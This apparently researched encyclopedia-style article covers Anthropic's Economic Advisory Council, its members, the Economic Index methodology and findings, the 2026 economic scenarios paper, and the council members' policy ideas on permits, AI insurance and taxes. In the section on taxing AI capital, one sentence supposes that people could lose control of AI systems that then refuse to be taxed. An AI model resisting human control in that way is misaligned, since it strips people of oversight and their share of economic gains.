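# Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council

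## Who sits on the council and what it was asked to do

Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council is a group of outside economists who advise Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, on how AI affects jobs, growth and the wider economy. Anthropic announced the council on 28 April 2025 and named eight members, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* reported. The council is part of a larger effort by the company to measure how people use Claude at work and to collect ideas for dealing with the consequences.

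The council has published nothing under its own name. Evidence about its work comes from Anthropic's publications, press reports and statements by individual members. Several members also publish their own research and opinions on the same questions, so a member's paper is not proof that the council discussed it.

### Where the council fits in Anthropic's economic work

From the start, Anthropic tied the council to the Anthropic Economic Index, its recurring reports and datasets on the work tasks for which people and firms use Claude. It launched the Index on 10 February 2025, eleven weeks before it announced the council (Anthropic, 2025). For the first report, the company took about one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its Claude.ai website. It used Clio, an in-house tool that groups conversations without showing researchers the originals, to match each conversation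 to a task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of around 20,000 work tasks. The researchers then totaled the results by occupation.

Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of the queries, though only 3.4% of US workers hold such jobs. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in three quarters of them. The report classified 57% of use as augmentation, in which the user works on a task or learns together with Claude, and 43% as automation, in which the user hands Claude a task to complete.

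Anthropic listed the weak points of this method. It could not tell whether someone editing prose with Claude was at work or writing a novel at home. It also could not see what users did with the answers, so a memo that Claude drafted and a person then rewrote would count as automation. The data left out customers on business plans. Anthropic asked economists and policy experts for input on the Index. Two future council members, Anton Korinek and John List, were among those who had already commented on early findings and drafts, according to the acknowledgments.

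Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025, two months after the council, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025), which linked the launch to predictions of heavy job losses by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic described the program as an extension of the Index that would offer research grants, hold forums for policy proposals and gather more economic data. The program's page offered $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, for empirical studies that researchers could finish in six months. Georgetown University hosted a symposium in Washington in September 2025, and the London School of Economics (LSE) hosted another on 5 November. That autumn Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program. In July 2026 it switched to larger grants. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda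 for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), it had $200 million for large projects and would directly fund nothing below $1 million, partly because it had found many small grants hard to manage.

Anthropic gave the council no formal place in this program. Neither the June 2025 announcement nor the program's page mentions the council, and neither identifies who judged the grant applications. LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025) names the London event's main speakers and two of its chairs. None of them is a council member, although one member, Silvana Tenreyro, teaches at LSE. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a list of policy ideas from that October, does connect the council to the program. In it, the company wrote that it had worked with economists and policy experts, including council members and participants in the Washington symposium.

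### The eight founding members

*Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research* (Shapiro, 2025) gives the fullest account of the members' professional positions. It is a trade article that relays the announcement, and Shapiro wrote it with help from ChatGPT. Biographies are available for four of the members, and they mostly match the article.

Anton Korinek's research came closest to the council's subject. He was a professor in the University of Virginia's economics department and its Darden business school. According to UVA Darden's page *Anton Korinek*, he studies how to steer AI progress toward shared prosperity and how to prepare for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. He also consults for the office that evaluates the International Monetary Fund's work, according to Brookings' page *Anton Korinek*.

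John Horton, an associate professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, studies online labor markets. His *Bio & Press Materials* also lists among his interests the effects of AI on labor markets and the use of AI to improve social science. His career list, *John J. Horton*, includes two years as staff economist at oDesk, a marketplace for freelance work, and summers at Uber and Airbnb. He was a US Army officer for five years. He also co-founded Expected Parrot, which makes open-source tools for automated social science.

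Council member Ioana Marinescu is a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania's School of Social Policy and Practice. She studies how employers' market power and new technology affect wages and employment. According to the Kleinman Center's biography, *Ioana Marinescu*, she was principal economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 2022 to 2024, where she helped bring labor markets into the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the first edition to address effects on workers explicitly. Her current work focuses on AI, safety nets and competition policy, according to the same biography.

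The other five brought different expertise:

- Tyler Cowen holds a chair at George Mason University and, as Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen* records, is chairman and faculty director of that center, which is known for market-oriented policy research. He is a generalist, and reaches a wide public through the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*.
- Oeindrila Dube is a professor of global conflict studies at the University of Chicago. She sits on the board of J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, and co-directs an initiative on inequality at the university's Becker Friedman Institute.
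- John List, also at Chicago, is best known for field experiments, which test economic behavior in everyday settings. He edited the *Journal of Political Economy* and worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers.
- Tomas Philipson, a health economist, was a member of that same White House council from 2017 to 2020 and for a time its acting chairman. He co-founded a consultancy, Precision Health Economics, and invests in healthcare companies.
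- Silvana Tenreyro is a macroeconomist. She was an external member of the Bank of England committee that sets British interest rates, and a president of the European Economic Association.

The council had more experience in government than in AI. Korinek and Horton were the only members whose biographies at the time named AI as a research subject, though Marinescu's work on labor was closely related. The Index needed people who could say what a shift in task use might mean for wages or hiring, and an economist can do that without having studied language models. But all eight members were economists, and seven worked in the United States.

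Anthropic chose a politically mixed group, and the members' outlooks on policy differ where they are visible. The encyclopedia entry *Tyler Cowen* describes Cowen's position as "state capacity libertarianism", which combines support for markets and technological progress with support for strong governance. Philipson served in Donald Trump's first administration. Marinescu enforced competition law under Joe Biden and studies how safety nets could spread the gains from AI. In October 2025, Anthropic quoted Cowen in favor of faster construction permits and Marinescu in favor of insurance for workers who lose jobs to AI. Service under a president is weak evidence of a person's views, however, and the posts held by Dube, List and Tenreyro give little indication of what they would want a government to do about AI. There is no public record of a discussion among the members, so it is unknown whether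 they argued with one another.

### The mandate

Anthropic defined the council's subject broadly, as AI's "impact on labor markets, economic growth and broader socioeconomic systems", but gave its members a narrower task. They would give "important input on areas where we can expand our research" for the Index and help guide the company's research on how AI changes the global economy. The business news site Verdict reported that Anthropic hoped policymakers, researchers and business leaders would use the results. Cowen linked to the announcement the next day in Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2025), quoted the sentence about new areas of research for the Index, and added that he was happy to be a member.

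That wording covers only research. Anthropic did not ask the council to advise on which models to release, what to charge for them or what to tell legislators. Policy became part of the council's work later, with the October 2025 ideas, so either the members' role grew or Anthropic interpreted the original mandate broadly.

Of the council's members, Korinek described the job in the most detail. He told Hendrick, in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, that he would "provide research guidance" on the economics of AI and its labor market effects. He would also comment on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact, to make sure that they "capture the full picture". This second duty goes beyond the announcement, because it involves reading a draft and perhaps objecting to it, rather than just suggesting topics before a study begins. Korinek saw the work as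 part of a wider effort to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating". These were one member's expectations near the start, reported by his own university's press office, and they don't show what the other members did.

### Membership, pay and terms

It is unclear how many people sat on the council after its first weeks. In June 2025 Hendrick counted Korinek among "10 economic thinkers", two more than Anthropic had named in April. Anthropic had called the eight an "initial cohort" and planned to add members as its research progressed, so two people may have joined in between, or the university may have miscounted. Hendrick names no one else, and the institutions in the article (Chicago, MIT Sloan, Wharton and LSE) all match members on the April list. There is no public announcement of an addition or a departure.

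There is also no current roster. Neither Anthropic's *Economics*, the home page of its economics team, nor *Economic Futures*, the page of its research fund, lists any council members. Biographies of Horton, Marinescu and Korinek still mention the council, but they may be out of date. Korinek has since joined Anthropic's staff, where he is lead author of the 2026 report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, so he can hardly still count as an outside adviser.

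Hendrick reported that Korinek took no compensation for the role, to keep his independence as a researcher. The public record doesn't cover the other members' pay, and neither they nor Anthropic appear to have said whether going unpaid was a rule for everyone or Korinek's own choice.

An unpaid adviser can still have ties to the company. Anthropic has a separate partnership with the Becker Friedman Institute, where Dube co-directs the inequality initiative. The partnership gives the institute's economists access to Claude, training in its use for research, and workshops on Anthropic's methods for measuring economic impact. Anthropic also partnered with LSE, Tenreyro's university, on the London symposium. Nothing suggests that either member arranged these partnerships or gained from them personally, and economists who study AI need data that only the AI companies hold. But a statement about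 fees does not cover such links, and anyone judging the council's independence would want to know about them.

Anthropic has not published the council's other terms of service, including how often the council meets, whether it meets as a body, how long members serve, and whether they may criticize the company's research in public. It has released no minutes and has not announced any duty to answer the council's advice or explain a decision to ignore it. Under the published terms, the council could have worked as a committee that reviewed each report or as eight people whom the staff occasionally emailed.

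### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust differs

Anthropic has another group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), with much firmer powers than the council. The Trust exists to hold the company to its stated mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to balance profit against a public good, and the trustees are supposed to help it keep that balance. They can appoint members of Anthropic's board, and they advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks and effects on society.

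Unlike the council's terms, the Trust's are public. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits; the company pays them only for their time and service. When a seat opens, the remaining trustees choose a successor in consultation with Anthropic. The council has no known power over anyone's appointment, so a member who thought Anthropic was mishandling its economic research could say so or resign, but could do little else.

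The Trust is still unproven as a check on the company. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, noted that critics still question the Trust's structure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, stepped down later that year to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer.

Ben Bernanke became a trustee of the Trust in July 2026. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including during the 2008 financial crisis, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2022 for research on banks and financial crises. He is also to advise on Anthropic's economic research, which is the council's subject too. Anthropic did not explain how his advice would relate to the council's.

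## The council and Anthropic's economic research

Anthropic has published a good deal of economic research since it announced the council. Economists usually thank the people who help them, so the acknowledgments and footnotes are the best place to look for the council's work. They mention one idea from Anton Korinek in 2025 and comments from Tomas Philipson in 2026. Korinek made the largest contribution of anyone from the council, after he joined Anthropic's staff.

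### How Anthropic makes an Index report

The later Index reports broadly follow the method of the first. For the third, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled one million conversations from one week in August 2025, again from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They left out conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible abuse, and Claude matched the rest to O*NET tasks. To protect users, the system dropped any category, such as one task in one country, with too few conversations or accounts.

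Claude also sorted the conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth, and in a "feedback loop", Claude does the task while the user reports back on the results. In the augmentation patterns, the user asks for an explanation, refines a piece of work with Claude, or has Claude check something the user has done. A few percent of conversations fit none of these patterns.

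The results depend partly on which model classifies the conversations. With Claude Sonnet 4, automation made up 49% of the August sample. When the researchers repeated the classification with the older Sonnet 3.7, they got 45%. Directive use had risen according to both models, but the four-point gap between them is a reason not to read much into small changes between reports.

The September report also covered business customers, whom the first report had not. Its second sample held one million records from the application programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Each record is a single prompt and its answer, even if they were part of a longer exchange.

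### The September 2025 report and Korinek's footnote

Directive conversations rose from 27% of Claude.ai use in the first report to 39% in August 2025, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Among API customers, 77% of use was automation and 12% was augmentation. Part of that gap exists because a company's program typically sends Claude some material and passes the answer to another system, often with nobody there to discuss it. Because each record covers a single exchange, the data probably also misses some back-and-forth.

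Appel and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the rise in directive use, with different consequences for workers. If better models had widened the range of tasks AI can complete, people who do those tasks faced a greater risk of displacement. If users had instead learned to delegate, workers who adapt well could see more demand for their skills and higher wages, while others fell behind.

In a footnote to this discussion, they thanked Korinek for an observation about how AI spreads. The footnote begins with a 1966 paper by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, who argued that education is valuable partly because educated workers put new technology to use sooner. A factory that bought electric motors, for example, needed engineers to work out how to rearrange production around them, so the technology spread slowly where engineers were scarce. Korinek's point was that AI might do some of this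 work itself. A small firm without programmers could ask Claude to write the code that connects Claude to its billing system. To the extent that AI can replace scarce experts, it could spread faster than earlier technologies and affect the economy sooner.

The same report has some evidence on each side of this idea. Customers were already using Claude to develop and evaluate AI systems, which accounted for about 5% of API traffic. But the researchers also found that complex tasks needed long inputs, and that a 1% longer input was associated with only a 0.38% longer output. They suspected that many firms would struggle because the necessary information was in scattered files or in employees' heads. AI can help with the technical part of adoption, but it can't retrieve information that nobody has written down. Appel and colleagues did not test Korinek's idea, and none of their figures depended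 on it.

### The January 2026 correction

The jump in delegation partly reversed within three months. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that directive use on Claude.ai had dropped to 32% in conversations from one week in November 2025. Augmentation again exceeded automation, by 52% to 45%. They still saw a long-run drift toward automation, whose share had been 41% in January 2025, but wrote that the August spike "overstated how quickly it was materializing".

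New features may explain some of the reversal. Claude had gained a persistent memory and the ability to create files, which may have encouraged people to work with it for longer. The measurement had also changed, because a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, sorted the conversations and the November sample included subscribers to the more expensive Max plan. A single week also may not represent the whole year. For example, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

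Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported the January findings as evidence that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. The Index can't show that, because it counts conversations and does not observe whether anyone lost a job. The same measure would have supported a gloomier headline four months earlier.

In the March Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less and refined their work with Claude more than newer users did. This led Anthropic to revise its suggestion from the year before that experienced, sophisticated users might automate the most. The longer-term users' conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment, and about three points more likely when the researchers compared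 people doing the same tasks. Experience may have taught them to use Claude better. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, or people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it.

In the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which makes it easier to tell a trend from an unusual week. It also linked survey responses from about 9,700 users to their activity. The users who automated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. But the survey reached only Claude users, and just 12% of the linked respondents were women.

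### Whom the researchers thanked

None of the council's eight founding members appears in the acknowledgments of the September 2025, January 2026 or March 2026 Index reports, all published after Anthropic appointed them. The September list alone has about 50 names. Korinek and John List had both received thanks in the first Index report, before the council existed.

The lists are a weak test, though, because they include Anthropic's chief executive and other leaders and seem to consist largely of staff. The researchers credited some outside help elsewhere, as they did with Korinek. In January they wrote that feedback from external researchers, whom they didn't name, had informed their choice of new measures. Those researchers may have included council members.

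Appel and colleagues had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade, assuming that the time saved on different tasks adds up. In a footnote to the January report, they credit Pascual Restrepo, an economist known for his work on automation, with suggesting that they account for slow tasks holding back fast ones. A teacher who prepares lessons more quickly with AI, for example, still spends the same hours in the classroom. When the researchers treated tasks as complements, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Restrepo is not one of the council's founding members, but his suggestion had a more visible effect on the Index than anything credited to them.

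Anthropic's economists also got feedback from other outsiders. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced a measure of workers' risk of displacement that combines what language models could do with what people already use them for. They thanked four people outside the company for feedback: Martha Gimbel, Anders Humlum, Evan Rose and Nathan Wilmers. None of the four was a founding member of the council, although the subject was close to the research of one founding member, Ioana Marinescu.

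### Korinek and Jones join the staff

On 11 March 2026, six days after that paper appeared, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, its in-house body for research on AI's effects on society. The institute merged three existing teams, including the economists, under co-founder Jack Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Korinek, one of the founding hires, took leave from the University of Virginia to lead a project on how, in Anthropic's words, transformative AI "could reshape the very nature of economic activity". Charles "Chad" Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, joined in June.

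Anthropic did not announce whether Korinek gave up his council seat. Its statement and *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (Waters, 2026) both introduced him as a Virginia professor without mentioning his year as an adviser.

The case against Korinek's move is that Anthropic lost an outside critic. He knew the economics of advanced AI better than anyone else on the council, and he had served without pay to protect his independence, an assurance that an employee can't offer. Anthropic also sells the product whose effects its economists measure, and it controls much of the data that others would need to check their work. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* described news outlets repeating in their headlines Google's finding that AI was helping workers and not replacing them.

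The companies argue that in-house research gives the public information it would otherwise lack. Clark told the podcast *Odd Lots* in May 2026 that Anthropic's work helps "produce better data for the world", even when the findings reflect badly on AI. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University, argued that his team helps policymakers by publishing quickly. Waters recounted Anthropic's promise that the Institute would report candidly and have access to information available only to builders of the most advanced systems. Anthropic also said that what the Institute learned from workers and communities would inform how the company acts. An adviser who occasionally sees a draft has much less chance to shape the research or those decisions.

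Both arguments are sound. Korinek can probably do more to improve Anthropic's research as an employee, but an unpaid professor would be freer to complain if the company suppressed an awkward result.

### *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*

The main product of the move so far is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which quantifies three scenarios for what AI could do to the US economy by 2030. Korinek and his colleagues attached no probabilities to the scenarios and stressed that they were not predictions. Korinek had argued for this approach a year earlier, while he was still an outside adviser. In September 2025 he told Tim Sablik of the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus* that nobody knew how fast AI would advance, so society should have plans ready for several scenarios, including radical ones.

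Their model treats the economy as a huge collection of single tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Each task goes to either a worker or capital (which here includes AI), whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, more tasks pass from workers to capital. In other cases, AI makes a worker more productive without replacing anyone. The tasks also depend on one another, so those that AI can't speed up limit the gains from those it can.

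AI directly affects only one of two groups of workers, those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). When AI takes over some of their tasks, demand for these workers falls, and some have to look for jobs elsewhere, such as in construction. This shift causes unemployment because wages adjust slowly and switching occupations is hard.

In the model, how workers and capital owners split the gains depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Over the long run, it can always build more machines, and the gains go to wages. Before 2030, it can't add capital fast enough, so the owners of existing capital earn higher returns.

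To build a scenario, the researchers choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people adopt it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces labor instead of assisting it, and how many new tasks appear for humans. They also set the strength of the two frictions. The table combines their results with figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
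|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | About 0.1 points higher than without AI | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Cognitive employment | Little change | About 4% lower | More than 20% lower |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. Because the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, workers as a group still earn about the same total income, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

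The researchers also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the median answers through the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, but it is based on the public's guesses and is not independent evidence that the scenario is likely.

In all three scenarios, faster research through AI adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because physical work such as running experiments still slows discovery. Korinek and colleagues called their estimate a likely lower bound. The model leaves out some ways automated research could speed up further automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth that some other economists have described.

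Other omissions matter more for workers. In the model, a wave of layoffs can't cause a recession, because people who lose their jobs don't cut their spending in a way that puts others out of work. Anyone who moves from an office job to another occupation immediately earns the normal wage there, although studies of displaced workers have found lasting losses. Both simplifications make the transition look easier than it might be. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced office workers move into. However, it also leaves out productivity growth in tasks that machines already performed before 2024, which could help sustain the labor share. Nor does it include catastrophic risks or political resistance to AI.

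The paper is some evidence that staff economists can publish unwelcome results, since its extreme scenario makes Anthropic's effect on office workers look bad. But it also depicts the company's technology as enormously powerful. Korinek and his co-authors stated that the views were their own and not necessarily Anthropic's.

They thanked 22 people for comments on an earlier version. The list includes Restrepo and other prominent economists, such as Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, and at least two Anthropic researchers, Zoë Hitzig and Eva Lyubich. Philipson is the only founding council member on it. Marinescu and Silvana Tenreyro are absent, though their fields, labor markets and macroeconomics, are central to the paper. The researchers did not specify what Philipson suggested or whether he commented as a council member.

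## The policy ideas of October 2025

Council members' policy advice is easier to trace than their help with the research. On 14 October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that named four members. Tyler Cowen supported faster permits, and Ioana Marinescu supported insurance for workers who lose jobs to AI. Anton Korinek supported a range of taxes on AI, and John Horton supported a value-added tax.

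Anthropic sorted nine ideas by how much AI might disrupt the economy. Four were for nearly all scenarios: grants for on-the-job training, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and permitting reform. Two were for moderate disruption, with measurable job losses and falling wages: aid for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or AI output. The last three were for fast change, with dramatic job losses and worsening inequality: public investment funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax, and new taxes on business wealth. Anthropic said the work was urgent because a growing share of users delegated whole tasks to Claude. That increase had partly reversed by November.

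Anthropic offered the ideas for study and wrote that they did not necessarily represent its positions. It did not issue its own framework until June 2026. It went further on two of the nine ideas, since permitting reform was already its policy and it believed that taxes on AI deserved "serious study", even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit.

Of the four members named, Cowen and Horton are each quoted for one sentence and Marinescu for part of one, while Korinek's proposal comes from a long research paper. Oeindrila Dube, John List, Tomas Philipson and Silvana Tenreyro are not named. Anthropic attributed most of the ideas to council members, symposium participants and independent researchers together, so it is unclear what the council discussed or whether its members agreed.

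Several of the most detailed proposals came from outside the council. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass suggested paying employers $10,000 a year per trainee, and Revana Sharfuddin of Cowen's Mercatus Center wanted to let companies deduct training costs as easily as they deduct AI systems. Tax policy expert David Gamage supplied the ideas on loopholes and business wealth. Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy proposed a British "AI Bond" that would invest in AI and share the returns.

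### Cowen on permits

Cowen wrote, "I am all for permitting reform—the energy sector included." Anthropic added that a large data center needs land use and environmental approvals, and often new power lines, which can take ten years or more because of state reviews. It also said that new power plants typically wait four to six years for permission to connect to the grid. Anthropic suggested that federal agencies analyze the environmental effects of common types of facility in advance, so that each new project needs a shorter review.

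One objection is that the reviews exist to protect neighbors and the environment, and a general analysis can miss problems at a particular site. Another is that this idea does little for someone who loses a job to AI, and might even speed up that loss. It would also help Anthropic, which needs data centers.

Anthropic replied that delays slow productivity and job growth and could push AI infrastructure abroad. The 2026 model by Korinek and his colleagues suggests a better answer. In the model, wages benefit more from AI once the economy can add capital quickly, so faster building could help workers. However, the model doesn't cover permits, and data centers are only one kind of capital.

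### Marinescu's AI insurance

Marinescu's idea was "AI insurance" modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US program of retraining and income support for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Congress created TAA in 1962 while lowering trade barriers. The country as a whole was expected to gain from trade, so it could afford to help the minority who lost. AI insurance applies the same argument to workers who lose jobs to AI.

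Marinescu (2025) gives the details in *Resilient by Design*, an essay in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*. The volume covers the economics of transformative AI and came out in December 2025, two months after Anthropic's post, and Korinek was one of its five editors, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

Marinescu proposed two programs because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, is for a period when people lose jobs but can find others. It combines longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay cut when a new job pays less. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 finds work at $50,000. Insurance that covered half the gap would pay $5,000 a year for a limited time. That gives the bookkeeper a reason to take the job now instead of waiting for a better one.

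The second program, the Digital Dividend, is for a world in which many jobs never come back. The government would tax the digital sector to pay everyone a small cash benefit, and would increase the benefit if work stayed scarce. Marinescu responded to the common worry that generous benefits discourage work by saying that research generally finds limited effects, and that these effects matter less when there aren't enough jobs.

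Anthropic presented her idea alongside a similar program, Automation Adjustment Assistance, proposed by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning. They suggested starting at about $700 million a year, close to TAA's funding, and adjusting the amount as displacement rose or fell. If helping each worker cost $10,000, for example, that budget would cover 70,000 people, and helping a million would cost $10 billion.

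These ideas predate the council. *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson 2021) urged the Biden administration to extend TAA to workers displaced by technology. In March, Manning (2025) called for work on an automation program.

The main objection is TAA's history. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) cited Anthropic's post among several proposals that treat TAA as a model, "often with little reflection on what worked or did not work". For more than six years after TAA began, officials approved none of 26 applications. The program later reached more people, but still a small share of those who needed it. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, while TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and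 fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

The evidence on the people TAA did reach is more encouraging than the program's reputation. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that TAA cost society a net $53,802 per participant, largely because people earned less while they trained. But Mathematica followed participants for only four years, which included the Great Recession, and they may have differed from the unemployed workers it compared them with. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman addressed the comparison problem by using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a worker got help depended partly on chance. He found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during training and then earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

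Wage insurance had especially good results. It was open only to workers over 50, so Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below that age. The insurance raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost. This supports Marinescu's decision to include it, but the result comes from older workers in a small program. If many office workers lost their jobs at once, they would compete for the same openings, and the insurance might help each of them less.

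A harder problem is deciding who lost a job to AI. Officials could at least compare a factory's claim with import figures. But suppose an accounting firm gives Claude some of three employees' work and then doesn't replace one who retires. The firm has laid nobody off, and the graduate it would have hired hasn't lost a job that insurance could cover. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* concluded that the country doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and should strengthen unemployment insurance and other general programs. Equitable Growth added that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI far more than a low-paid worker laid off for some other reason.

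Marinescu accepts that any test would wrongly admit some people and wrongly reject others. She has suggested that a layoff might count if the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and the employer has recently invested in it. Employers can also provide evidence. New York requires them to disclose AI automation in layoff notices, and the labor law site OnLabor wants other states to follow. However, an employer may prefer to blame AI for cuts that had another cause, or to leave AI out of the notice.

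The critics have the stronger argument on eligibility, but that doesn't justify rejecting the benefits Marinescu chose. Wage insurance works the same way whatever caused the layoff. Congress could offer it to all displaced workers, which would cost more but avoid the need to prove why each worker was laid off.

### Korinek and Lockwood's taxes on AI

Korinek developed his proposal with Lee Lockwood, another economist at the University of Virginia, and not for Anthropic. Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School wrote a response to their paper in September 2025, a month before the post. An editor's note to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), *The future of tax policy*, discloses Korinek's council position and adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it.

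Their starting point is that governments depend on taxing work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. If AI reduces labor's share of income, that revenue shrinks relative to the economy. A 25% average tax on labor income raises 15% of GDP when labor's share is 60%, but only about 11% when it is 45%, the level in the extreme scenario that Korinek later published.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, pointed out that the labor share can fall without reducing total wages if the economy grows enough. The government could then collect as many dollars from workers as before. But capital income would be very large and probably concentrated among few people, and a government that wanted to spread the gains would have to tax something other than work. If AI instead displaced workers without much growth, the government would need another source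 of revenue even more.

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the technical version of the argument, which has two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government can tax what people buy. One way is a token tax, a charge that sellers would pay on the tokens they sell to users. Tokens are the small units of text that a model processes.

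In the second stage, AI systems also absorb a growing share of the economy's resources. They might run companies by themselves and spend the proceeds on more data centers and power plants, with few employees to pay and little taxable profit. Output would be huge, but little of it would go to wages or household purchases. To give people a share, the government would have to tax the resources AI systems accumulate, for example through a compute tax on hardware or computing power.

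The two taxes distort different choices. A token tax on a household's chatbot raises its price relative to other things the household could buy, so people use it somewhat less. A compute tax changes how companies produce. Suppose a hospital could spend $100 on computing to save $110 in other costs. A 20% compute tax raises the price to $120, so the hospital sticks with the old method. The economy loses the $10 gain, and the government collects nothing from the hospital. Korinek and Lockwood wrote that, in the first stage, such a tax would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

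A token tax does the same damage if it applies to businesses. An accounting firm would pass the tax on in its fees, its clients would pass it on in their own prices, and products that went through many companies would carry the most tax. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only final users and exempt AI used in manufacturing or research. This would also exempt Anthropic's sales to companies that build Claude into their products, so it might cost Anthropic less than a tax on all tokens.

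Final users are hard to separate from businesses, and the Index researchers had the same trouble telling work from private use. A flat charge per token also takes a larger share of the price of a cheap model than of an expensive one. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) supports the tax and proposes collecting it at the point of sale and checking companies' token counts through audits, some of which still pose unsolved technical problems. Charging a percentage of the price would be simpler, and Korinek and Lockwood noted that governments could collect a token tax through an existing sales or value-added tax.

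For the second stage, they compare the government's problem to harvesting. If people take too much of the AI systems' capital each year, it grows slowly and leaves less for later. If people take too little, they never benefit from the growth. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. At that rate, a tax on $50 trillion of AI capital would raise $2 trillion a year.

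Weinzierl raised two doubts about this part of the argument. If people still control the AI, taxing capital is less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. Such taxes may discourage some investment, but that would matter little in a very rich economy, and they can help persuade the public that the system is fair. If people have lost control of the AI, it isn't clear why the systems would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood present the second stage as hypothetical, and a compute tax is their least urgent proposal. Anthropic nevertheless listed it with the token tax under moderate disruption, although an economy in which AI systems are major consumers would differ from today's much more than that label suggests.

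### Horton and the value-added tax

Horton said that "value-added taxes are non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing." A value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on consumption collected at each stage of production. Each business charges VAT on its sales and gets credit for the VAT it paid on its inputs. The United States is the only one of the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries without a national VAT. Anthropic added that the tax would give governments detailed information about who sells what to whom, which could be useful if AI were changing production quickly.

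The following example, with a 10% VAT, shows how the tax partly enforces itself.

| Sale | Price before tax | VAT charged | Credit for VAT paid | Sent to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill sells wood to a furniture maker | $100 | $10 | None | $10 |
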